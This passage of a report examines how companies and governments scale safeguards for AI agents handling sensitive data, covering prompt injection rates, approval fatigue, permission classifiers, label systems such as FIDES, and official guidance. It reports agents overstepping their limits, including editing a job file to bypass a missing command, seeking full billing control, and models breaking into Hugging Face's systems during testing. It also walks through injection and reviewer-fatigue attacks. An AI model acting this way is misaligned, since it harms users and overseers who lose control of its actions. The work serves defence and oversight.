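To use the formula for agents, a company would need a new source for the probabilities, since temptation and clearance levels describe people. Cheng and colleagues admit that their figures are guesses, but argue that every access decision is a guess and that the formula mainly needs to rank requests correctly. They compare it to setting insurance premiums. Insurers can use records of past storms, but attackers, unlike storms, look for the weakest target, so a ranking of agents by past attacks may fail once attackers know about it.

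Risk figures taken from prompt injection tests depend on what the testers count as a successful attack. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* gives two rates, 21.7% and 1.2%, for the same recorded agent behaviour. Those rates would put the risk for the £10,000 payroll sheet at £2,170 or £120, and only the higher figure would call for extra safeguards.

The rate also changes when attackers adapt. Willison describes how *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most of the defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the success rate rose above 90% for most of them. Human attackers defeated all 12 in a competition with 500 participants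 and a $20,000 prize fund. A company that had put 1% into the formula would have estimated a risk of £100 when the true figure could have been above £9,000.

Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of losing £10,000. The expected loss is £100,000 whether or not the attacks are independent. If they are, about ten agents will fail and the company can plan for the cost. If one message works on all of them, there is a 1% chance of losing £10 million at once. Fuzzy MLS uses only the expected loss, though its designers suggested extending it to cover how much the loss could vary.

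Speed is another difficulty. The abstract of *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that malicious users may do damage before anyone acts to limit it, and that estimating the risk may take a long time. An agent can make hundreds of requests while a person is still reading the first alert. In *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*, a National Security Agency paper, Gregory and Loscocco also noted that commonly deployed systems couldn't reliably support such controls.

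A cautious company could avoid most of the guesswork by applying Biba's low-water mark to the reader level in the formula. After Ana's assistant reads the stranger's email, its level might drop from 5 to 1. The formula then puts the chance of a leak at almost 100% and the risk at the full £10,000, so the software denies access to the payroll sheet. The Rule of Two gives a similar result without arithmetic, because it assumes that an agent that reads untrusted text may do whatever the attacker wants.

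Once the company assumes that an attack will succeed, the safeguards depend on how much the agent could leak or damage. The company can estimate that harm more easily than an attacker's chance of success, and it can also reduce the harm. A £200 limit on payments caps the loss from each one, and the company can restore a deleted database from a backup that the agent can't reach.

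## Does human approval protect the most sensitive work?

Many schemes that scale safeguards rely on human approval for the most sensitive work. Meta's Rule of Two, for instance, lets an agent combine all three risky properties if a person checks its actions. But approval protects a secret only if the person refuses the harmful request, and in one large test people refused only about one in seven. Labels can help by reducing the number of requests a person has to read.

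### Approving nearly everything

Until recently, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asked users by default before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure isn't alarming by itself, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one in 1,000 were dangerous. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks. A plan describes the work in plain language and needs only one decision, while a command interrupts the user in the middle of something else. Some of the difference may arise because users reject safe plans when they prefer another design.

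Many users also avoid approval requests. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands in advance. Some of these rules approve any Python code, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval switched off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains, so even a user who reads every request carefully could approve it.

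### One dangerous command each

To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and nothing dangerous ran either way.

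Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate model, called a classifier, allows or blocks the agent's actions. The classifier blocked 937 commands (89%), whereas the testers had blocked 143 (13.6%).

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Classifier allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

If each command had needed approval from both the classifier and a human reviewer, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Adding human review helps little if the reviewer approves most of what they see.

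The testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is approval fatigue, the habit of approving without checking that develops when people see too many requests. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if customers let it work with fewer interruptions. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so an engineer changing a live payroll database might read more carefully than they did. But engineers would have to do much better than the testers before their approval could be relied on as a last defence.

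Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for risky work.

An attacker could exploit reviewers' fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Perplexity name this fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries. For example, a prompt injection might make an agent ask for 50 trivial approvals before it asks to send the payroll sheet.

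### What the classifier doesn't know

Auto mode has become the default mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design, in which a classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't argue to the classifier for a bad action, and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier.

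In an early evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

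Consent is hardest to judge when the request is vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests. For example, a user might ask an agent to cancel "the stale jobs" for a range of tickets when only some of those jobs belong to the user. That version let most out-of-scope actions through.

Part of the reason was that the classifier didn't review edits to files inside the project. When an agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect. Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their result with Anthropic's 17%, because their test deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

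*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the automatic checkers in three products on the same 128 tasks. Each checker reviewed the actions of its own product's agent.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex, from OpenAI | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
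| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Stronger models didn't reliably help. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared to cut Claude Code's misses to one in 24, but only because it refused requests for a closer review, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The model also blocked far more permitted actions.

The checkers mostly lacked information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that neither the request nor the tool results had stated, such as one letting the agent delete only the user's own files. The researchers added one sentence to each request saying whose objects the agent could change, and in which part of the system. The checkers then approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. When the agents repeated all the tasks with that sentence included, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

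The sentences were complete because they came from the benchmark's answer key, but an ordinary user would leave gaps. Still, a person may do more good by taking a minute to set the limits of a task than by approving 100 commands afterwards. The user knows which files are theirs, and the checker may have no way to find out unless the user says so.

Codex's checker also shows how a judgement of harm can override a limit. It rates both how clearly the user authorised an action and how much harm the action could do. Even with the limits stated, it approved 16 of 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. An action the user hadn't allowed, such as deleting a colleague's old file, is still unauthorised even if it may do little harm.

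### When people write the rules

People can also set limits once and let software apply them to every task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

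One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that a model passed on. The third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
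| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules gave the weakest protection because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about.

The assistant did not need private data for its task, so a "never" rule would have blocked both of its attempts to read that data without hindering its work. Only 10 of the 35 people who could set this rule chose it. The assistant read the bank transactions of 17 of these 35 people (49%), compared with 12 of the 34 people (35%) who decided every action individually. An "ask" rule on a sensitive file only postpones the decision until the user is busy.

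People in this study caught a much larger share of bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. Checking was probably easier because there were only 18 requests, they were in plain language, and more than a third were improper. But nobody had real money or messages at risk, so the exact rates may not carry over to real use.

Software professionals seem to regard sensitive data as different. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who use agents and surveyed another 115. Participants were more comfortable granting limited, low-risk access and drew firmer boundaries around sensitive data, privileged access and destructive actions. The researchers also advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference. If Ana approved her assistant's last 50 emails because she was tired, a product that learned from those approvals might mistake her fatigue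 for a preference.

### Where to spend attention

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives an idea of how many actions need a person. It covers a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls because privacy rules prevented staff from reading them.

About 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way, but this figure is an upper limit because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

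People were involved in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks but 67% of those for the most complex, perhaps because nobody can approve every step of a long job. Experienced users of Claude Code approved fewer individual actions but interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people need to be able to step in when it matters but don't need to approve everything.

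If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, an agent that takes 500 actions a day will take about four irreversible ones, few enough for a person to review properly. But the share will vary with the job. Nearly half of the sampled calls were for software engineering, where programmers can often restore an earlier version, while an assistant like Ana's sends email all day, which usually can't be undone.

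Irreversibility is also too narrow a test for sensitive work. Opening the payroll sheet doesn't change it, but does send the salaries to the operator of a hosted model, and Ana can't take them back. An organisation therefore also needs sensitivity labels to identify the actions that deserve attention.

Asking about more actions can even make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited budget and compares a guard that sends a person five actions a day with one that sends 500. In its model, the second can have the worse outcome. The catch rates from Anthropic's study show how. Suppose that five of an agent's 500 daily actions are dangerous:

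```
ask about all 500:     5 dangerous × 5%  = 0.25 blocked per day
ask about 20 of them:  4 dangerous × 17% = 0.68 blocked per day
```

The second filter misses one dangerous action, but the reviewer is less tired and so stops more than twice as many as with the first. Both results are still poor, so any action that would be disastrous needs a rule that blocks it outright. Claude Code now has such rules, which Anthropic calls "hard denies". In auto mode, they are meant to stop the classifier from ever approving an action that sends secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

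Organisations can also choose reviewers more carefully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating people between tasks, checking that they have the expertise to judge the output, and not using reviewers who benefit from approving it. The last suggestion is harder to follow for very sensitive data, because the more tightly an organisation restricts a file, the fewer people can check what an agent does with it. If Ana's assistant drafts a message after reading the payroll sheet, the reviewer has to be in the sheet's reader set, which contains only Ana and Ben. Ana wants the message sent, so Ben is the better reviewer, but he may be unavailable.

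### Using labels to ask less often

Labels can show which actions an attacker couldn't have influenced, so that the software needs to ask only about the rest. PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, aims to finish as many tasks as possible with as few approvals as possible. They use two measures:

- **Human-in-the-loop load** is the total number of approvals needed across all the tasks the agent completes.
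- **TCR@k** is the share of all tasks that the agent completes with at most *k* approvals each. TCR@0 is therefore the share it completes without asking anyone.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks. It finishes one without asking, finishes another after three approvals, and fails the third after eight. Its load is three, because failed tasks don't count. Its TCR@0 is one in three, and its TCR@3 is two in three.

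The researchers compared four agents on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini.

| Agent | Total approvals | Tasks completed with no approval | Tasks completed with any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 48.2 | 24.3% | 62.5% |
| Basic agent with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% | 62.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% | 64.3% |
| PRUDENTIA | 16.4 | 59.1% | 69.8% |

The basic agent asks for human approval before every consequential action. With labels, it asks only when an action would break a policy. This cuts approvals by a third without changing how many tasks it completes. FIDES hides untrusted text from the main model, so more of its actions comply with the policies. PRUDENTIA also shows the model the labels and policies, and before the model opens a hidden text, has it explain why it needs the text and what it will do next.

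PRUDENTIA helps more with a stronger model. With GPT-5, total approvals fell from 52.0 for the basic agent to 7.3 for PRUDENTIA, or about one for every ten completed tasks. The share of tasks completed without any approval rose from 35.1% to 72.7%.

A low load can be misleading on its own, because an agent that fails the difficult tasks needs fewer approvals. With the older GPT-4o, FIDES had a load of only 7.8, but it completed 56.3% of tasks, while the basic agent completed 72.2%. TCR@k avoids this problem because a failed task lowers the score.

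No people took part in these tests. Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a reviewer would allow the legitimate ones and stop every attack. The results for Claude Code suggest that real reviewers would stop far fewer attacks. PRUDENTIA's smaller number of requests also helps with this problem, because a person who sees one request for every ten tasks has less reason to approve by habit.

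### One email or ten actions

PRUDENTIA needs fewer approvals partly because it changes what it asks the user to approve. If it opens a harmless email that lists ten tasks and doesn't ask the user first, the user has to approve all ten actions. If it first asks the user to read and endorse the email, and the user agrees, the context window stays trusted and the ten actions run after that single decision.

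If the agent only has to report what the email says, it is better still to open the email without asking, because showing text to the user isn't a consequential action and needs no approval. PRUDENTIA therefore has to predict what it will do next. In one test, a user wanted summaries of three appointments and a password-reset link from an email. PRUDENTIA predicted that it wouldn't need any restricted tools, so it opened the hidden texts and finished without asking the user anything.

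Endorsing an email makes more depend on a single answer. If an attacker wrote one of the ten items, a user who approves each action separately can catch the strange payment when the agent requests it. A user who endorses the email has to notice the payment while reading, or it goes through with the other nine items. A user with one short email to read may well do better than one answering the tenth request of the afternoon, but the researchers didn't test this.

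PRUDENTIA doesn't let a user declassify a whole file in advance, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the recipient and the occasion. Instead, once the agent has read untrusted text, the user must approve each action that would release restricted data, so approval is still required where a mistake could expose sensitive data.

Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the labels and source of the data in approval requests, since an attacker can't change the labels. Otherwise, Ana might see only "Send email to the outside firm?" A better request would include the full draft and a note that the assistant wrote it after opening the payroll sheet and an email from an unknown sender.

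### Mistakes that labels allow

Labels can replace approval as a defence against attacks but, as Kolluri and colleagues state, they don't show whether the agent has understood its task. A model can misread a request or invent a fact even when everything in its context window is trusted, and the resulting action will comply with every policy.

Anthropic describes three cases from its own staff's use of Claude Code that auto mode caught, none of which it attributes to an attacker. In one, the agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes on about 2,000 machines and prepared deletions that would have ended other people's work. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to get a role with full control of the account.

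A sensitivity label could have blocked the public report, because the site's readers weren't allowed to see it. A label wouldn't have helped with the other two actions, which moved no secrets and involved no untrusted text. Those needed a check on what the user meant and how much damage the action could do. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

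Ana's payroll sheet can go wrong in the same way. If she asks her assistant to enter a 3% pay rise and it enters 30%, both policies allow the change, because every label is correct: the request is trusted, and the figures stay in a sheet that only she and Ben can read. If the company required approval for any rise above 10%, Ana would have a single request to review, and it would show the 30% figure.

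## What do governments and products require now?

Very little of what governments have published on this question is binding yet. Cyber security agencies have issued advice, and the European Union has a law on human oversight that starts to apply in December 2027. Companies that sell agents have built their own rules into their products, and several of these rules combine more than one measure.

| Rule or product | What sets the safeguards | Status |
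|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Data and stakes decide whether to use an agent, and stakes decide who approves its actions | Advice |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Stakes, autonomy and context of use | Law, not yet applicable |
| NIST's controls for agents | Harm from a breach of the data or system | Proposed |
| Singapore's framework | Data, permissions and stakes | Advice |
| Classified networks | Data | In use |
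| FIDES in Microsoft's Agent Framework | Sensitivity and trust labels, checked against limits on each tool | Experimental product |
| Microsoft Purview | Data | Product |
| OpenAI's Operator | The website and the stakes of the action | Product launched in 2025 |

### Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks only

In May 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group made up of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

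A task therefore has to pass a test of its stakes and a test of its data. Ana's assistant fails the data test because it can open the payroll sheet. An agent that maintains a company's public website might pass the data test but fail the stakes test, since it could delete the site.

Within those limits, the agencies want each agent to have only the permissions its task needs. In one of their invented examples, an agent that installs security patches can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it, even though the insider isn't in the IT group authorized to delete them. The agencies recommend running agents where they can't write to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete logs.

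Several agents have to agree to an action with moderate stakes, and a person also has to approve one with high stakes. The agencies' examples of actions that need a person's approval include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need approval.

These tiers include approval for high-stakes actions, even though the advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks, because a task can become riskier once it has started. The agencies want to prevent an agent with permission for harmless work from moving on to something more dangerous by itself.

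Approval by several agents is useful only if the same deceptive message doesn't fool them all. Agents running the same model may all be fooled, but the guidance doesn't ask for different models.

The guidance has no rule for mixing data of different sensitivity in one context window. The agencies warn that tools and memory add data to the window, and that an agent's collection of sensitive information attracts attackers. They recommend software that looks for data leaks, and they want agents to consider how far each source can be trusted. But they don't specify how to label an output when the window holds both public and secret text, or who may lower that label. Having the agent assess its sources also relies on the model's judgment, which a prompt injection may already have compromised.

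Ana's company could therefore follow the advice on permissions and approval but still send out a detail from the partner's notice. The agencies also recommend that agents show where key parts of a response came from, which could help the person approving the email. But if the agent left out the source, that person would have to recognise the detail without help.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires this oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it, or do both.

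The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This requirement addresses the approval fatigue seen among Claude Code users, but the article doesn't set a minimum share of bad actions that reviewers must catch.

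Article 14 specifies the number of reviewers in only one case. When a system identifies people remotely from their biometric data, such as their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under the law.

A system's purpose largely determines whether it is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including choosing between job applicants. If Ana's assistant ranked candidates, Article 14 could apply even if every CV were public. An agent that summarised a company's trade secrets wouldn't be high-risk for that reason alone. Data sensitivity still matters indirectly, because the law aims to limit risks to fundamental rights, and a leak of medical records could violate someone's right to privacy.

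Article 14 doesn't apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act containing Article 14.

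Under the original schedule, every rule in the Act would have been in force by August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late, which made the law more burdensome than expected. Until the new dates, a company can use Article 14 as a guide to good oversight but has no legal duty to follow it.

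### NIST and Singapore

American federal agencies already match security controls to the harm a breach could do. Under a 2004 standard from NIST, the US standards agency, they give separate ratings of low, moderate or high to the harm that could result from disclosure of information, improper changes to it and loss of access to it. In each category, a system takes the highest rating of any information it holds. The highest of the system's three ratings then determines the starting set of controls, which agencies choose from a NIST catalogue called SP 800-53.

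The rating covers more than secrecy. A public table of drug doses would rate low for disclosure but could rate high for improper changes. However, agencies set the rating before the system runs, as a high-water mark for the whole system, so it stays the same when an agent that had read only a press release opens a payroll sheet.

NIST plans to adapt the catalogue for AI through "overlays", which adjust the standard controls for a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents, but both were still proposals in October 2026. (NIST changed "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" in the project's title that month to comply with an executive order.) NIST is also publishing a series on how agents should prove their identity and permissions, which includes Booth's *Design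 Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

Singapore's framework, which IMDA published in January 2026, uses data sensitivity more directly. Organisations consider it when deciding whether to use an agent and when assessing how much risk the agent would pose. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* explains that access to sensitive data or external systems helps determine whether a job suits an agent. For the risk assessment, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) lists sensitive data alongside how much error the field can tolerate. A hospital can tolerate less error than a film club, for example, because a mistake in its records could injure someone.

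The Singaporean government identifies an agent's ability to change things, such as by updating a customer database or making a payment, as a separate concern.

 

MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* also warns that people tend to trust an automated system too much once it has performed well for a while. IMDA updated the framework on 20 May 2026. The new version adds case studies on this problem, teams of agents, and agents from outside suppliers, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

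### Models on classified networks

Governments that use language models for classified work mostly rely on separating their networks, the same principle as running one agent for each level. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had installed GPT-4 for American intelligence agencies in a cloud disconnected from the internet. The model could read files there but not learn from them, so a secret in one person's question couldn't become part of the model and appear in an answer to someone else.

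Amazon and Microsoft run separate clouds for Secret and Top Secret work. Other developers have adapted their models to these settings. In June 2025, Anthropic announced versions of Claude for national security customers and said these models refused less often when working with classified material.

With separate clouds, an outsider's email can't reach the model directly, and the model can't send a Top Secret file to the public internet. But separating data by classification level doesn't enforce need to know. Two analysts with Top Secret clearances may work in different compartments, and a shared assistant that could search both sets of files might reveal one analyst's sources to the other. The software still has to check who is asking and track which files went into an answer.

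### FIDES becomes a product

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its software for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes the release as experimental. Each piece of content can carry a trust label (trusted or untrusted) and a sensitivity label (public, private or "user identity"). "User identity" covers the most sensitive material, such as passwords and personal data. Combined content is untrusted if any part of it is untrusted, and it takes the sensitivity label of its most sensitive part.

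Developers set limits on each tool. They can block untrusted input to a tool that changes files, and they can cap the sensitivity of the data a tool may send. The software compares these limits with the labels before the tool runs.

Microsoft's example is an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. An attacker submits a report with a hidden instruction to open a file called `.env`, where programmers often keep passwords, and post its contents as a public comment. Suppose the developer lets the main model read the report in full, and the instruction deceives it:

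1. The agent reads the report, which the software labels untrusted and public.
2. It opens the password file. The software allows this but labels the contents private, so the context window becomes private too.
3. It tries to post a comment. The comment tool accepts only public content, so the software stops it.

The passwords don't appear on the public page, but they have entered the context window, so if the model is hosted, its operator has received them.

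By default, a violation returns an error and the tool doesn't run. A developer can instead have the software ask a person, who sees the tool's name and the label that caused the problem. A trial mode tracks labels without blocking anything. Microsoft suggests starting with it on an existing agent to find out how much legitimate work the rules would stop.

Another default hides untrusted text from the main model, as in Costa and colleagues' design. It doesn't hide trusted secrets, which matters for Ana's update. With sensible labels on her four items, the default settings would produce this:

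| Item | What the main model receives | Sensitivity of the window afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Press release | The full text | Public |
| Partner's notice | The full text | Private |
| Payroll sheet | The full text | User identity |
| Stranger's email | Only a name | User identity |

If the email tool may send only public content, the software blocks the update, even though the stranger's instruction never reached the main model. This limit applies whoever the recipient is, so it would also block a message to Ben. A developer could avoid this by offering one email tool for colleagues and another for outsiders. But the three levels alone don't record who may read something, so a "private" file about one client could still end up in a message meant for another.

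Missing labels are a further weakness. According to Microsoft's documentation, the software treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted and public. The release announcement describes it as trusted and public, so developers should test the version they install. Microsoft calls the documented default secure because a forgotten label leads to stricter handling, which is true for trust but not for secrecy. If a developer forgot to label the tool that opens the payroll sheet, the sensitivity check would treat everyone's salary as public.

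Microsoft acknowledges that FIDES is prone to label creep and is considering ways to limit it. When Microsoft published the documentation, FIDES worked only with agents written in Python.

### How Purview labels Copilot's writing

Microsoft Purview manages the sensitivity labels on a company's emails and documents. An administrator ranks the labels by priority. According to Microsoft's 2025 documentation, a document that Copilot writes from several labelled files inherits the highest-priority label among them. If an employee asked Copilot for a document based on a Public press release and a Highly Confidential payroll sheet, the draft would be labelled Highly Confidential, even if it contained no salaries.

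Inheriting the higher-priority label works like a join when labels run from less to more sensitive, but it works less well when labels admit different groups of people. Suppose one label admits only the team working for Oil Company-A and another only the team working for Oil Company-B. A summary of files from both should be open only to people on both teams. If it inherits only the higher-priority label, everyone on that label's team can read material from the other team's files. An inherited label also protects a document only if other software respects it, and Copilot failed to do so with confidential emails in early 2026.

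### Watching the agent at the bank

Consumer agents often work on websites that carry no sensitivity labels, so a product can set its safeguards by the type of site instead. Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025, could work alone on ordinary sites but had a "watch mode" for particularly sensitive ones, such as email and financial services. In watch mode, the user had to supervise the agent closely, and it paused if the user became inactive or left the page.

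Operator also had protections that didn't depend on the site. It handed control to the user to type passwords and card details, and OpenAI said it didn't collect what the user entered. Operator was meant to ask before placing an order or sending an email, and to decline some high-stakes tasks, including bank transfers.

A site's address is easy to check before the agent reads the page, and most people would agree that a bank deserves more care than a recipe blog. But the address is only a rough guide to how sensitive the data is. An inbox may contain only newsletters, and a user might paste medical details into a form on an ordinary site. Watch mode also depends on the user's attention, and keeping a page open doesn't guarantee that anyone is reading it.

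### Is the official advice too cautious?

Taken literally, the Five Eyes advice rules out much of what people already use agents for. Programmers let agents read private code and change working systems, and an office assistant needs access to its user's mail to be of much use. In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers reported in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), 70 per cent said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system with nobody checking its work.

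Advice that so many organisations ignore may also do less good than a looser rule they would follow. A company that has already decided to let an agent handle its payroll needs to know which protections to add first. If its security team refuses, employees may connect an agent themselves, much as officials found ways around the rigid classification system that JASON criticised. About a quarter of the survey's respondents had seen an AI system connect to something without security approval.

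The agencies also want organisations to use AI for riskier work that involves sensitive data. In a notice on 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which includes ACSC, said agents could become a "powerful force multiplier" for cyber defenders. Defending a network can involve its logs, unrepaired flaws and most important systems. The directorate encourages organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and then expand what agents may do, with human approval for "high-impact or sensitive actions", which leaves room for agents to take some sensitive actions eventually.

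The agencies urge caution mainly because nobody can yet test an agent well enough to rely on it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that small changes in wording can alter the result of a security test, and that tests only partly reflect real conditions. Until the methods and standards improve, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containing and reversing damage over efficiency.

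The July notice gives an example from OpenAI's own testing. OpenAI was testing a group of models' hacking ability, and to get the solution, the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share AI models. The incident shows that models can pursue a goal well outside the limits their developer intended. It doesn't show how an ordinary office agent would behave, because OpenAI had deliberately left off some of the safeguards that its released products have.

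The survey also gives some support for caution. Three in four organisations had experienced at least one AI-related security problem or warning sign in the past year, and only 49% said they could see and audit everything an agent did. The agencies advise starting with narrow access and widening it as confidence grows. An executive at the security company Illumio told Zorz that organisations often start with broad access instead and plan to restrict it once they understand the agent better, but rarely reach that point.

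A smaller incident shows why choosing low-risk tasks isn't enough. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to a news report about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal. The agency repeated its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but booking a gym class would have seemed to be one. It also recommended that people review and approve what an agent does, particularly when its actions could affect other users.
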